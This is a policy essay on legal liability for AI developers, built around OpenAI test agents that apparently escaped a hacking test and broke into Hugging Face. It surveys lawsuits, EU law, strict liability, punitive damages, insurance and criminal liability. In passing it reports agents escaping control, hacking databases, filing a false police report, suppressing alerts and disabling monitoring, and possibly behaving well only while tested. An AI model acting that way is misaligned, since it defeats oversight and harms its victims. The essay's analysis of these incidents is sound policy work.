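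| California v. OpenAI, 16 November 2026 | Public nuisance; unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices | Changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties and surrender of profits | No reported ruling or response in court by 17 November |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman, 1 June 2026; injunction request 28 September | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and others | Damages and penalties; a temporary ban on developing new models without outside oversight | Injunction request pending in mid-November |
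| Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and others v. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies, 12 November 2026 | Unlawful business practices; public nuisance | A halt to more capable models | No response or ruling by 13 November |

LASST's lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff sue over a business practice that breaks another law. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna, but required the spending to be independent of the lawsuit. OpenAI will probably argue that LASST's three briefings were a prelude to suing.

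*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that LASST's lawsuit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. Winning might change less than LASST hopes. One requested injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation or causing its agents to do so. If the next escape surprised OpenAI as the one behind this suit did, the company might not have breached the order. LASST also requests a broader ban on knowingly using unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. This would do more because it could cover careless testing before anything escapes.

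California's own suit avoids several of these problems. The attorney general can sue without having lost money, can seek penalties, and can act on danger to the public as well as past harm. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction, much as Klonick did in July.

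The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that most cases of misaligned behaviour were of low severity and had little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Both could be true, since an agent can briefly escape its limits without hurting anyone. These were at most partial or temporary losses of control. Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious they were, and the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

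A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or safe streets, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. Courts differ on how broadly to apply the concept. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld the liability of paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not extend to the marketing of lawful products.

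California has good evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk, because OpenAI was running the test to find out how dangerous its models were. The state's case for harm to the public is weaker, since the main victim was one company. The state tries to address this by citing later discoveries, including access to foreign government databases that hold health information. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint also refers to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can still do that, California can more easily argue that the danger is continuing.

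The deception claim depends least on AI, because a judge would not have to decide what an agent knew or who controlled it. California alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that its test environments were secure and its monitoring robust, while failing to follow its own policies. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that these statements were likely to mislead people, but it does not have to show that OpenAI meant to mislead them.

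Deception could also bring larger penalties than the losses of control themselves. The law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading communication instead. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on advertising because the courts counted deceptive marketing messages individually.

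According to Boone, OpenAI has publicly responded that the state singled out one company for a problem that all the major laboratories have found. This is a reasonable complaint about the choice of defendant, but it is a poor legal defence because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand held this in a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios. OpenAI would have a better defence if it could show that no laboratory could have prevented the escape at reasonable cost, but its own estimate about monitoring makes that difficult.

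### Asking judges to stop development

In its June complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs accused OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT and releasing it carelessly, and blamed it for harm to children, suicides and help given to mass shooters. The complaint was not about escaped agents. The later request for an injunction concerns models that OpenAI has not released. A judge may ask whether such a broad order is needed to stop the wrongs alleged in the original complaint.

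OpenAI responded that it had paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had further safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Judges are less inclined to grant an urgent order against something a defendant has already stopped. But in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its pause ended on 1 October, so this argument against an urgent order is now much weaker.

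The nonprofits' suit goes much further, because it covers five groups of companies and would halt more capable systems altogether. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes agents that got into an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia. LASST's Whitmer is among the plaintiffs' lawyers.

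According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits say five practices are unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack others, or that can escape their developers' control. They also want a judge to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable systems without human involvement.

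Existing law does not support the claims against these practices equally. Hacking breaks a statute, though the problem of knowledge remains. No California statute forbids a company to develop artificial general intelligence, so the plaintiffs have to show that doing so is a nuisance or unlawful in some other way. The companies could reply that Senate Bill 53 requires them to publish safety plans and report incidents, and that these requirements make sense only if legislators expected them to keep building these models. A judge might well conclude that legislators should decide whether to impose a general halt.

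The plaintiffs' best material is the defendants' own statements. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These statements are good evidence of what the executives knew, but much weaker evidence that a particular model breaks a particular law. If a court punished such candour too readily, executives would become less willing to discuss the risks openly.

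Companies could also be sued for agreeing among themselves to slow down. Bot Mutiny mentions a CBS News report of a separate suit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company made an illegal agreement to slow AI development. A court order or statute binding all of them would be legally safer than a private pact.

### Regulators and investors

On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. The FTC can act against unfair practices without proving intent, but it has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

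The FTC's chairman has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, so the agency is unlikely to accept a claim by a company under investigation that an agent acted alone. This is an enforcement policy rather than a ruling, and courts can disagree with it. Like section 1714.46, it rules out one excuse, but the rest of the case must still be proved.

Anthropic has told prospective investors that the law on liability for agents is unsettled. Companies selling shares have good reason to disclose such risks, because investors can sue over omissions, so the statement is not an admission of liability. But it is accurate, and it would be hard to reconcile with a later claim that the company did not know its agents' conduct could create legal problems for it.

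### Liability law in the European Union

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law for these disputes, the AI Liability Directive, which covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused the harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. That presumption would have helped a victim who could show that a company had monitored an agent carelessly, but not how the carelessness led the agent to act. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal that October. Victims who want to prove fault still depend on the laws of each member state.

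The new Product Liability Directive remains in force, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, but only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. A 1985 directive still governs older products. Under the new directive, software, including AI, expressly counts as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively hard for a victim to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume that point once the victim shows it is likely.

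If an AI assistant sold in France in 2027 wiped a family's photographs from their home computer, the family could claim compensation under the directive without proving that the developer was careless. A company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under the directive, which compensates only human beings and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

A developer may also escape liability in Europe for an unreleased model, because it is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Using a model inside a business in the EU might count as putting it into service, but a test in an American laboratory would be hard to describe that way. Unless the member state has removed this defence, a developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence might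 appeal to the developer of a model whose behaviour nobody fully understands, but it fails if existing tests would have revealed the danger.

### The AI Act and its research exemption

The AI Act gives the Commission powers over developers but does not compensate victims. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The duties it enforces with these powers took effect a year earlier, so they applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the Commission could not yet fine providers for breaching them.

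The Commission's AI Office has sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found that either company broke the law.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the model reaches the market or enters service, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research before release. Read literally, these provisions favour OpenAI, because its research model was never meant for release and ExploitGym was a test.

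The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and one could argue that this phrase describes what happened on Hugging Face's servers. But the Act uses it for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory to see how a system performs in its intended use, and an accidental escape is not obviously such a trial.

A better reply is that companies that already sell the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, so it would be strange to exempt development completely. OpenAI could answer that this duty covers how it developed the models it sells, but not every experiment with other models.

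The exemption covers only testing done before a model reaches the market, so it is weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already released Sol, and switching off the filters does not change that. Sol ran only about one in twenty of the agents involved, so an investigation limited to Sol would miss most of the attack. The Commission could still ask why OpenAI ran a model it sells without monitors.

The choice between these readings matters more for future systems than for this break-in. On the broadest reading of the exemption, a developer could keep its most dangerous model in the laboratory for years, use it only for research, and stay outside the Act until it released the model. The Commission might then have no power under the Act to inspect the model until after it had escaped.

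## How should liability be designed before a catastrophe?

Lawsuits can compensate people for harm, and the threat of them can also prevent harm, which is called deterrence. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on monitoring that cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The monitoring would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But the developer saves $5 million by skipping it if strangers would bear the loss. If the developer would have to pay for the accident, buying the monitoring leaves it $5 million better off on average, so it has a reason to do so without being ordered to.

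Liability fails to deter the worst harms. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a company can lose only what it has. If an accident that kills a million people would already bankrupt the company, it has no further financial reason to keep the toll from reaching two million. After an irrecoverable loss of control, there may be no court to order payment and nobody left to sue.

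Leading AI companies would run out of money well before that point. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of insurance, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the think tank CSIS. Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own funds to pay a $1.5 billion settlement, according to Econofact. Investors value these companies at far more than these amounts, but victims could not count on that value because few people would buy shares in a company that had just caused a catastrophe.

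### Dogs and tigers

Under a negligence rule, the woman in the park whose dog escaped because of a factory fault in its clip owes the cyclist nothing. If she had been walking a tiger, she would have to pay for his injured wrist. The law makes keepers of wild animals strictly liable, so they pay however careful they were. Anyone who keeps a tiger knows from the start that it is dangerous. Traditionally, a careful dog owner has to pay only if they already knew their dog was dangerous, although many US states now have tougher laws on bites.

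Strict liability also influences decisions that negligence cases rarely examine. Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or needed such a big car. Similarly, a developer that carries out all the standard tests is unlikely to be found negligent, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail, because the court doesn't ask whether it should have built the model at all. Under strict liability, the developer has to ask this itself, because it will pay for the harm the model causes.

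American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Driving kills many people but doesn't qualify because it is so common. Using AI is now common too, but only a few companies train the most capable models.

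The first condition is harder to establish. The Hugging Face break-in is limited evidence that advanced AI is abnormally dangerous, because OpenAI was running its test without monitors and had ignored several warnings. It shows more about what can happen when a developer is careless than about the danger that remains when one is careful. A better argument for strict liability is that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer was careful. Under strict liability, a victim would have to prove only that the developer's system caused the harm, not what went on inside the laboratory.

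Strict liability was gaining support by October 2026, according to Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026). At a Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt it, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would move risk from society to the companies seeking revenue from AI.

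A Rhode Island bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), takes a middle course. According to BillTrack50 (2026), a developer could avoid liability by proving that its system met the standard of care expected of a human doing the same job. A human security tester who broke into an uninvolved company would fail that standard, so OpenAI probably couldn't use this defense, however carefully its staff had behaved. A committee held the bill for further study in March.

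None of these rules can make a company pay more than it has. If a strictly liable developer can pay at most $20 billion, liability gives it no more incentive to prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe than a $20 billion one.

### Paying for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil proposes charging companies for catastrophic risk when they cause a smaller harm that a court can deal with. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Nobody asked the system to deceive or coerce anyone. A system with the same disregard for people but more patience might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control, so the company was lucky to discover the problem through a smaller harm.

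Ordinary damages would cover the patients' injuries. Weil would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the larger catastrophe that the company had risked. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024), he gives a formula for the amount owed to each victim:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- **S** is the victim's punitive damages.
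- **N** is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.
- **CP** is the loss this victim suffered.
- **CT** is the total compensable harm that the company should have expected to cause.
- **EP** measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the expected injury also halves the risk, EP is 1. If it cuts the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
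- **EA** is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

The last two terms raise the punitive damages for incidents that resemble the catastrophe. If the system in the drug trial had merely added up some doses wrongly, the patients might be just as ill, but fixing its arithmetic would do little to prevent an escape. EP would therefore be low, and so would the punitive damages.

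A company also cannot reduce its liability much by preventing small incidents without reducing the larger danger. If it halves CT without reducing N, each remaining victim's share of the damages doubles. It does better by reducing N, unless it can eliminate compensable incidents completely.

Weil suggests that evaluators estimate N by listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and estimating, for each one, the chance that the system is able to do it and the chance that it would do it if able. The total is a lower bound because the evaluators will not think of every way. The estimate has to reflect what a reasonable person with the company's information would have believed before running the system, so the company doesn't owe less just because no catastrophe occurred.

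### A hypothetical bill for $500 billion

Suppose that running a system carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. It also carries a 1-in-50 chance of a smaller incident with a single victim, who loses $100 million and can sue. No other compensable harm is possible.

The punitive damages must be $500 billion for the company to face the full $10 billion in advance, because $500 billion multiplied by 1/50 is $10 billion. Weil's formula gives the same answer. N is $10 billion, CP is $100 million, and CT is one-fiftieth of CP, or $2 million. With only one kind of incident, EP equals EA, so S is $10 billion × 50, or $500 billion.

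This depends on treating CT as an expectation formed beforehand. Weil also suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done, which would make CT equal to CP here and reduce the punitive damages to $10 billion. The company would have a 1-in-50 chance of paying that, so in advance it would expect to pay $200 million, or 2% of the expected catastrophic loss. A legislature that adopted the formula would need to specify that CT is the expectation formed beforehand.

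No AI company could be relied on to pay $500 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses a more practical benchmark of about $20 billion, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. If the company can pay at most $20 billion, its expected liability is $400 million, which is 4% of what it should be. That still makes many precautions worth buying, including the $5 million monitoring, but it is far too little to make the company treat the catastrophe as its own loss.

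Weil recognises this limit and expresses it as a ratio. If there are 1,000 of these smaller incidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but only up to 10 times that sum if there are 10. In the hypothetical there are 20, so with $20 billion available the method works for harms of up to $400 billion. Covering $10 trillion would require 500 incidents per catastrophe.

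The bill is also extremely sensitive to the estimated odds:

| Hypothetical chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe | Expected loss | Damages needed if an incident has a 1-in-50 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $500 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $5 trillion |

Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by at least as much as the rows of this table. Weil replies that juries don't have to find the one correct figure and can choose one within the range that reasonable estimates support. But when that range runs from $50 billion to $5 trillion, the choice of expert witness might affect the damages more than the developer's conduct does. A rule that starts with a small, fixed multiple of the victim's loss would deter less but be much easier to predict.

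American law would also be an obstacle. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes that current law greatly limits punitive damages. In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that awards more than nine times the victim's loss will rarely be constitutional, and the hypothetical award is 5,000 times the loss. In 1993, however, the Court upheld an award 526 times the loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. Weil's reasoning is similar, but his proposal would extend it much further.

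### The temptation to hide an incident

A developer that would owe $500 billion if anyone traced an incident to it has a strong reason to keep quiet. If telling Hugging Face whose agents were behind the break-in had exposed OpenAI to punitive damages on this scale, its lawyers might have advised against it.

Companies are already slow to disclose incidents, sometimes because they do not know about them. Kahn writes that Anthropic took months to tell the authorities that its agent had made a false report to the Philadelphia police and tried to fill in US visa applications, apparently because the company had only recently found the incidents in its logs. Heavy penalties for incidents could discourage companies from searching their logs.

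Developers might also learn to prevent the visible incidents without making their systems any safer. Weil accepts this in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and says this is why the formula should weight EP so heavily. That weighting helps after an incident, but if a developer has prevented every incident that might lead to a lawsuit, courts have no case in which to apply the formula.

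Part of the solution is to make hiding an incident worse for developers than the incident itself. Illinois now requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. For less serious events, CSIS proposes copying the US aviation system, in which pilots file tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year because the reports are anonymous and give them some protection from enforcement. Such protection can coexist with Weil's scheme because punitive damages require a victim. The law could protect reports of near misses that hurt nobody and still penalise developers for concealing other incidents.

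### Making developers insure themselves

If the law required developers to buy insurance before running a dangerous model, victims of a moderately large accident could collect even if the developer went bankrupt. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect laboratories and charge careless developers more, because they would have to pay the claims. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance.

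Insurers have sometimes made industries safer. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its codes became the basis for much building law. But CSIS also discusses cyber insurance, where Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. By reimbursing ransoms, they may even have helped finance the criminals. An insurer assessing an AI laboratory would have the same difficulty as cyber insurers in seeing what its customer is really doing.

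Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk altogether. CSIS reports that American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Specialist policies typically stop at $25 million to $50 million. Requiring $20 billion of cover would therefore amount to a ban until someone sold that much. People who think these systems should not run yet may welcome that, but in that case legislators should debate a ban openly.

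The market for AI insurance may improve. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that policies worth billions could exist by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but treats loss of control as a separate class of catastrophe that needs its own arrangements. Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for the harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns of this and proposes tying liability to checks on the limits placed on an agent and on its behaviour while it runs.

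### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover a major accident alone. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared pool afterward. The federal government backs both, and the Act caps the operators' liability.

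CSIS describes an industry proposal for AI insurance, with about $500 million of cover for each company and a shared pool in the low tens of billions. Suppose five developers had to fund a $25 billion pool equally. Each could lose $5 billion because of a rival's accident, and so would have a reason to complain if a rival lacked monitoring. But the pool would also weaken deterrence, because the company at fault would pay only a fifth of the pooled cost unless the others could recover their money from it.

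CSIS warns that AI is less suited to such a scheme than nuclear power. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator. Businesses use AI models in millions of ways, and one defect could hurt thousands of businesses at once. This is a good objection to using the scheme for ordinary AI failures, but it has less force for a system that escapes from a laboratory, because only a few companies could have built it and regulators know where they are.

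Weil argues that the cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for deterring accidents, since a company has no financial reason to prevent losses above it. He also argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for AI systems much more powerful than today's. Even the largest pool in the industry proposal would cover well under 1% of a $10 trillion loss.

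A footnote to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests a more promising approach, in which the government would act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a premium based on the risk. In the hypothetical, the developer would pay $10 billion before it ran the system. This avoids several weaknesses of punitive damages, because the government would not have to wait for an incident, find a victim or collect $500 billion from a company that lacks it. The premium would influence the developer's decision beforehand, even if the catastrophe would leave nobody to compensate. Officials would still have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe, and developers would have a strong incentive to dispute the estimate. But a wrong premium is easier to correct than a wrong verdict, because officials can change the premium for the next model.

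### Joint and personal liability

Aguirre would impose strict, joint and personal liability for the most dangerous systems, which he identifies by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would give narrower systems safe harbours, conditions under which a developer avoids the stricter rules. A company that could detect tumours with either a narrow tool or a general agent would then have a financial reason to choose the narrow tool. Liability could therefore influence what companies build as well as how carefully they build it.

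The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Aguirre co-founded, published model legislation along similar lines in July 2026. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare developing the most advanced models abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for harms such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, major disruption to critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion of property damage. The bill does not cover systems that do a single task in a constrained setting.

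The liability would be "joint and several", so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible developers. Suppose one company trains a model and another makes it more capable, and the second goes bankrupt after the model causes a disaster. The first would have to pay everything, so it has a reason to be careful about whom it lets modify its model. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), criticizes developers for using contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that cannot test or fix the model. The bill would void contracts that make other firms cover a developer's liability. It would also exempt deployers and users from its strict rule, though victims could still sue them for negligence.

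The bill's harm threshold is a serious weakness. The break-in at Hugging Face would fall far below it, and so would most of the incidents Weil wants to use as warnings. The bill would apply only once the harm was catastrophic, when the developer is least likely to be able to pay. It could still work well for a disaster costing a few billion dollars. For anything much larger, it would need to require insurance, which it does not.

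Personal liability addresses a different problem, which is that an executive who takes a reckless gamble may become very rich if it succeeds, while the company pays if it fails. The model bill extends liability to people who control a developer through "day-to-day managerial authority", but excludes passive investors and board members without such authority. This could put a chief executive's own fortune at risk. It would add little to the money available after a catastrophe, but it might make the executive read a warning about missing monitors more carefully. The effect would disappear if the company could reimburse the executive, so the law would also have to restrict reimbursement.

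### Should executives go to prison?

An executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or an insurer. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Murphy has said that executives could face jail.

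The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the US federal computer-crime statute. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes its liability standards. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable only if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage.

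This would remove the main obstacle to applying computer-crime law to a case like OpenAI's, which is the need to prove that someone at the company knew about the attack. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking ability, so the trial would be about its safeguards. The bill could not apply to the July break-in, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

But it is harsh to imprison someone for what they only should have known. Criminal law sometimes requires even less proof of fault. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over food that rats had contaminated in one of its warehouses. The prosecution did not have to prove that he intended this or knew of each violation, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct it. The Court allowed a defendant to argue in his defense that he was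 powerless to do so. Park received a $250 fine, a the penalty that is easier to defend without proof of fault than a prison sentence.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes strict criminal liability for developers whose agents cause risks to society as a whole, comparing them to chemical companies that pollute rivers. It also gives the counter-argument that researchers are already trying to make AI safe enough. If no laboratory yet knows how to meet the standard, a conviction would not show whether the developer had been careless. Prison is easier to justify for executives who recklessly ignore a specific warning or conceal an incident. Reserving prison for them would also reduce the danger, raised by Danaher, of punishing scapegoats.

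### Protection in return for safety promises

Some legislators would reduce liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February 2026 as Senate Bill 3444, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to either publish both a safety protocol and a transparency report, agree to follow EU safety requirements, or make a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

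OpenAI backed the bill (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). The best argument for such a shield is that a developer gives up something in exchange for certainty. Courts may take years to decide what reasonable care means for AI, and a company that follows all expert recommendations could still be ruined if a jury later disagrees.

However, the bill requires very little of developers in exchange. Publishing a protocol takes little effort, and the bill's summary does not list the protocol's quality as a condition of protection. If a developer carelessly let a system escape and hundreds of people died, victims who could prove negligence but not recklessness would get nothing from the developer. The shield would also apply to the largest harms, where the incentive to be careful is already too weak.

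Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass, and Anthropic supported a rival bill with incident reporting and safety plans. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, which opposed the shield, as saying that 90% of people polled in Illinois also opposed it, but his group ran the poll and framed the question as an exemption for AI companies. As of April, the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) listed a committee referral on 18 February as the last action. In July, Illinois enacted a law that requires incident reports and outside audits, though CSIS notes that it attaches no legal consequence to the audit results.

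Other states have considered a better bargain. An Ohio bill would let licensed independent organisations check AI systems, and courts would then presume that the developer was not liable for the risks checked. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the checkers or hid a serious risk discovered later. Connecticut has enacted a milder pilot in which passing a check counts as evidence in a lawsuit but does not block the suit. A CSIS report sponsored by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this approach, recommends it.

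Connecticut's version suits advanced AI better. A check covers what experts know how to look for at the time, and a developer that learns of a new danger afterwards should still have a reason to act. Ohio's presumption would preserve that reason only if victims could prove the developer had concealed what it learned.

### Why many people would rather regulate

Opponents of strict liability fear it would stop useful work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that uncertainty about American liability law left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care providers struggling to buy insurance in the 1980s. It adds that nearly all cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts establish few facts and set few precedents. According to Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Kevin Frazier, a scholar of AI law, worries that differing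 state rules would hurt small developers most. Republican senators at the hearing Roll Call covered were more concerned about falling behind China.

Weil replies that liability slows a project down only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want developers to slow down. That does not always hold, because a developer does not collect all the benefits. Suppose a medical model would earn its developer $5 billion, save everyone else $25 billion, and carry $10 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $20 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $5 billion by going ahead. Governments should therefore not rely on full liability alone. They could also pay for some of the benefits, for example through prizes or research subsidies.

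Strict liability could also change who controls AI. Kahn warns that it might curtail open-source development and push AI companies to enter their customers' industries. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot take them back or monitor how people use them, yet the Future of Life Institute's bill would hold it liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. A developer that has to pay for a law firm's mistakes with its model may prefer to offer legal advice itself.

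Some dangers fall outside liability however the law defines it. A company that publishes its methods may cause its rivals to rush, but Weil accepts that nobody could realistically sue it for a rival's accident. Developers could move to countries with weaker rules, and governments that build AI are often immune from lawsuits.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung therefore see liability as a way to fill gaps until regulators can take over. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers put other people at risk. Developers also know more than regulators about their own systems, and liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge even where no official has thought of a rule.

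Congress can adopt both. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

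Weil's argument is more convincing for losses that a company can pay, and strict liability with compulsory insurance would give developers good reasons to be careful. The case for regulation is stronger when the loss is irrecoverable. Weil himself says that if smaller incidents are unlikely to come first, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs. Nobody knows how many smaller incidents will come before an irrecoverable one, and a system that can recognise when it is being tested might not cause any. Approval at release would also come too late for a system that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

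## How can duties be assigned before the system runs?

A rule that takes effect at release doesn't cover a system that escapes during a test, so some duties have to be in place before the developer first runs the system. At that point nobody knows much about what it will do. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general, and writers on technology call it Collingridge's dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know which changes it needs. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

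AI developers can have only weeks to act before it is too late. OpenAI's monitors already covered much of its other work in June 2026, so extending them to the hacking test would probably have taken fairly little work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company had to rebuild its research systems while its projects waited. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admits to "great cost and delays", and many jobs were still on hold in mid-August.

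Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse once they discover a mistake. This favours assigning duties early and expecting to revise them. Early rules about particular dangers may well be wrong, but deciding who can stop a test and who must be told about a problem is useful even if nobody has predicted what the problem will be.

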